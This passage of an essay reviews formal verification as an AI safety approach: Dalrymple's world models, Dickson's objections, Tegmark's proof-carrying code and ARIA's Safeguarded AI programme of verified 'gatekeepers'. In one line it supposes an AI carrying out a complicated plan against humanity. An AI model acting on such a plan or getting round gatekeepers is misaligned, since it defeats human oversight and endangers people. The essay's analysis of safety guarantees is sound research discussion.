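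The world model is the most ambitious part. The options range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through causal models that experts have checked, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. For human behaviour, which is too complex to predict, one suggestion is to list a set of possible behaviours and prove safety for all of them. VerticalCAS requires this for its pilots, and the tools had to simplify that requirement.

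To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- **A model can include its own uncertainty.** If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. This can be a weak guarantee, however. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it is only 37%.
- **Dangerous AI would itself need accurate predictions.** An AI that could carry out a complicated plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. But that doesn't mean people could understand or check them, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.
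- **Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world.** A world model at least makes them explicit. This seems the strongest of the three, although it supports writing assumptions down more than it supports calling the result a guarantee.

### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are unrealistic in the near term. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

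The threats that worry people most are the hardest to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new DNA sequence would harm someone would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Measuring the body's initial state would be just as hard. By 2024, a multi-year effort to map a human brain had covered about a millionth of it and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

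A reader, in a reply published with the essay, calls this a straw man. The proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Verifying that doesn't require simulating the body, so this example answers the argument about complexity. But the proof wouldn't show that everything the machine makes is harmless, because it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

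Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. A user of an online chatbot has even less information for checking this. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests that cryptographic proofs and supply-chain security may help. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but argues that many papers substantially overclaim.

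Dickson also argued that AI would do little to remove these obstacles before it became superintelligent. That argument is now partly out of date. AI has quickly become helpful in finding proofs, as Dickson expected, but there is less evidence so far that it can supply trustworthy models of bodies or societies.

### Verifying the code that AI writes

Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* proposes using a powerful network to write ordinary software, together with a proof that the software meets a written specification. People would deploy the software instead of the network, so the network itself would not need to be verified. Finding the code and the proof may be very hard, but checking the proof is easy, and Tegmark says a suitable checker takes 300 lines of Python. An earlier talk of the same title describes a toy example in which an automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a trained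 network, rewrote it in Python and proved it correct for all numbers.

In tests that Tegmark reports, AI systems wrote both code and proof from a specification in 27% of cases for the language Lean, 44% for Rust and 82% for Dafny. When they only had to write the proof for existing code, they succeeded in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. Newer models probably do better. The approach avoids the loose bounds and size limits of network verifiers, but it still needs a specification. For recognising pedestrians, that specification is missing whether a program or a network does the task. Tegmark also expects that only part of a network's knowledge can be extracted.

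Safeguarded AI, the main public programme in this area, has moved in a similar direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began it in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it dropped a strand that would have trained specialised AI for the task. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway.

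According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. As of May 2026, the first applications are in cybersecurity. Results from an earlier US defence programme in that field are somewhat encouraging, as its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those results concerned hacking, so they don't contradict Dickson's point about guarantees for physical outcomes.

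The programme is due to end in late 2027. Neural controllers remain within its scope, and energy grids, transport and medical devices are possible later applications. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
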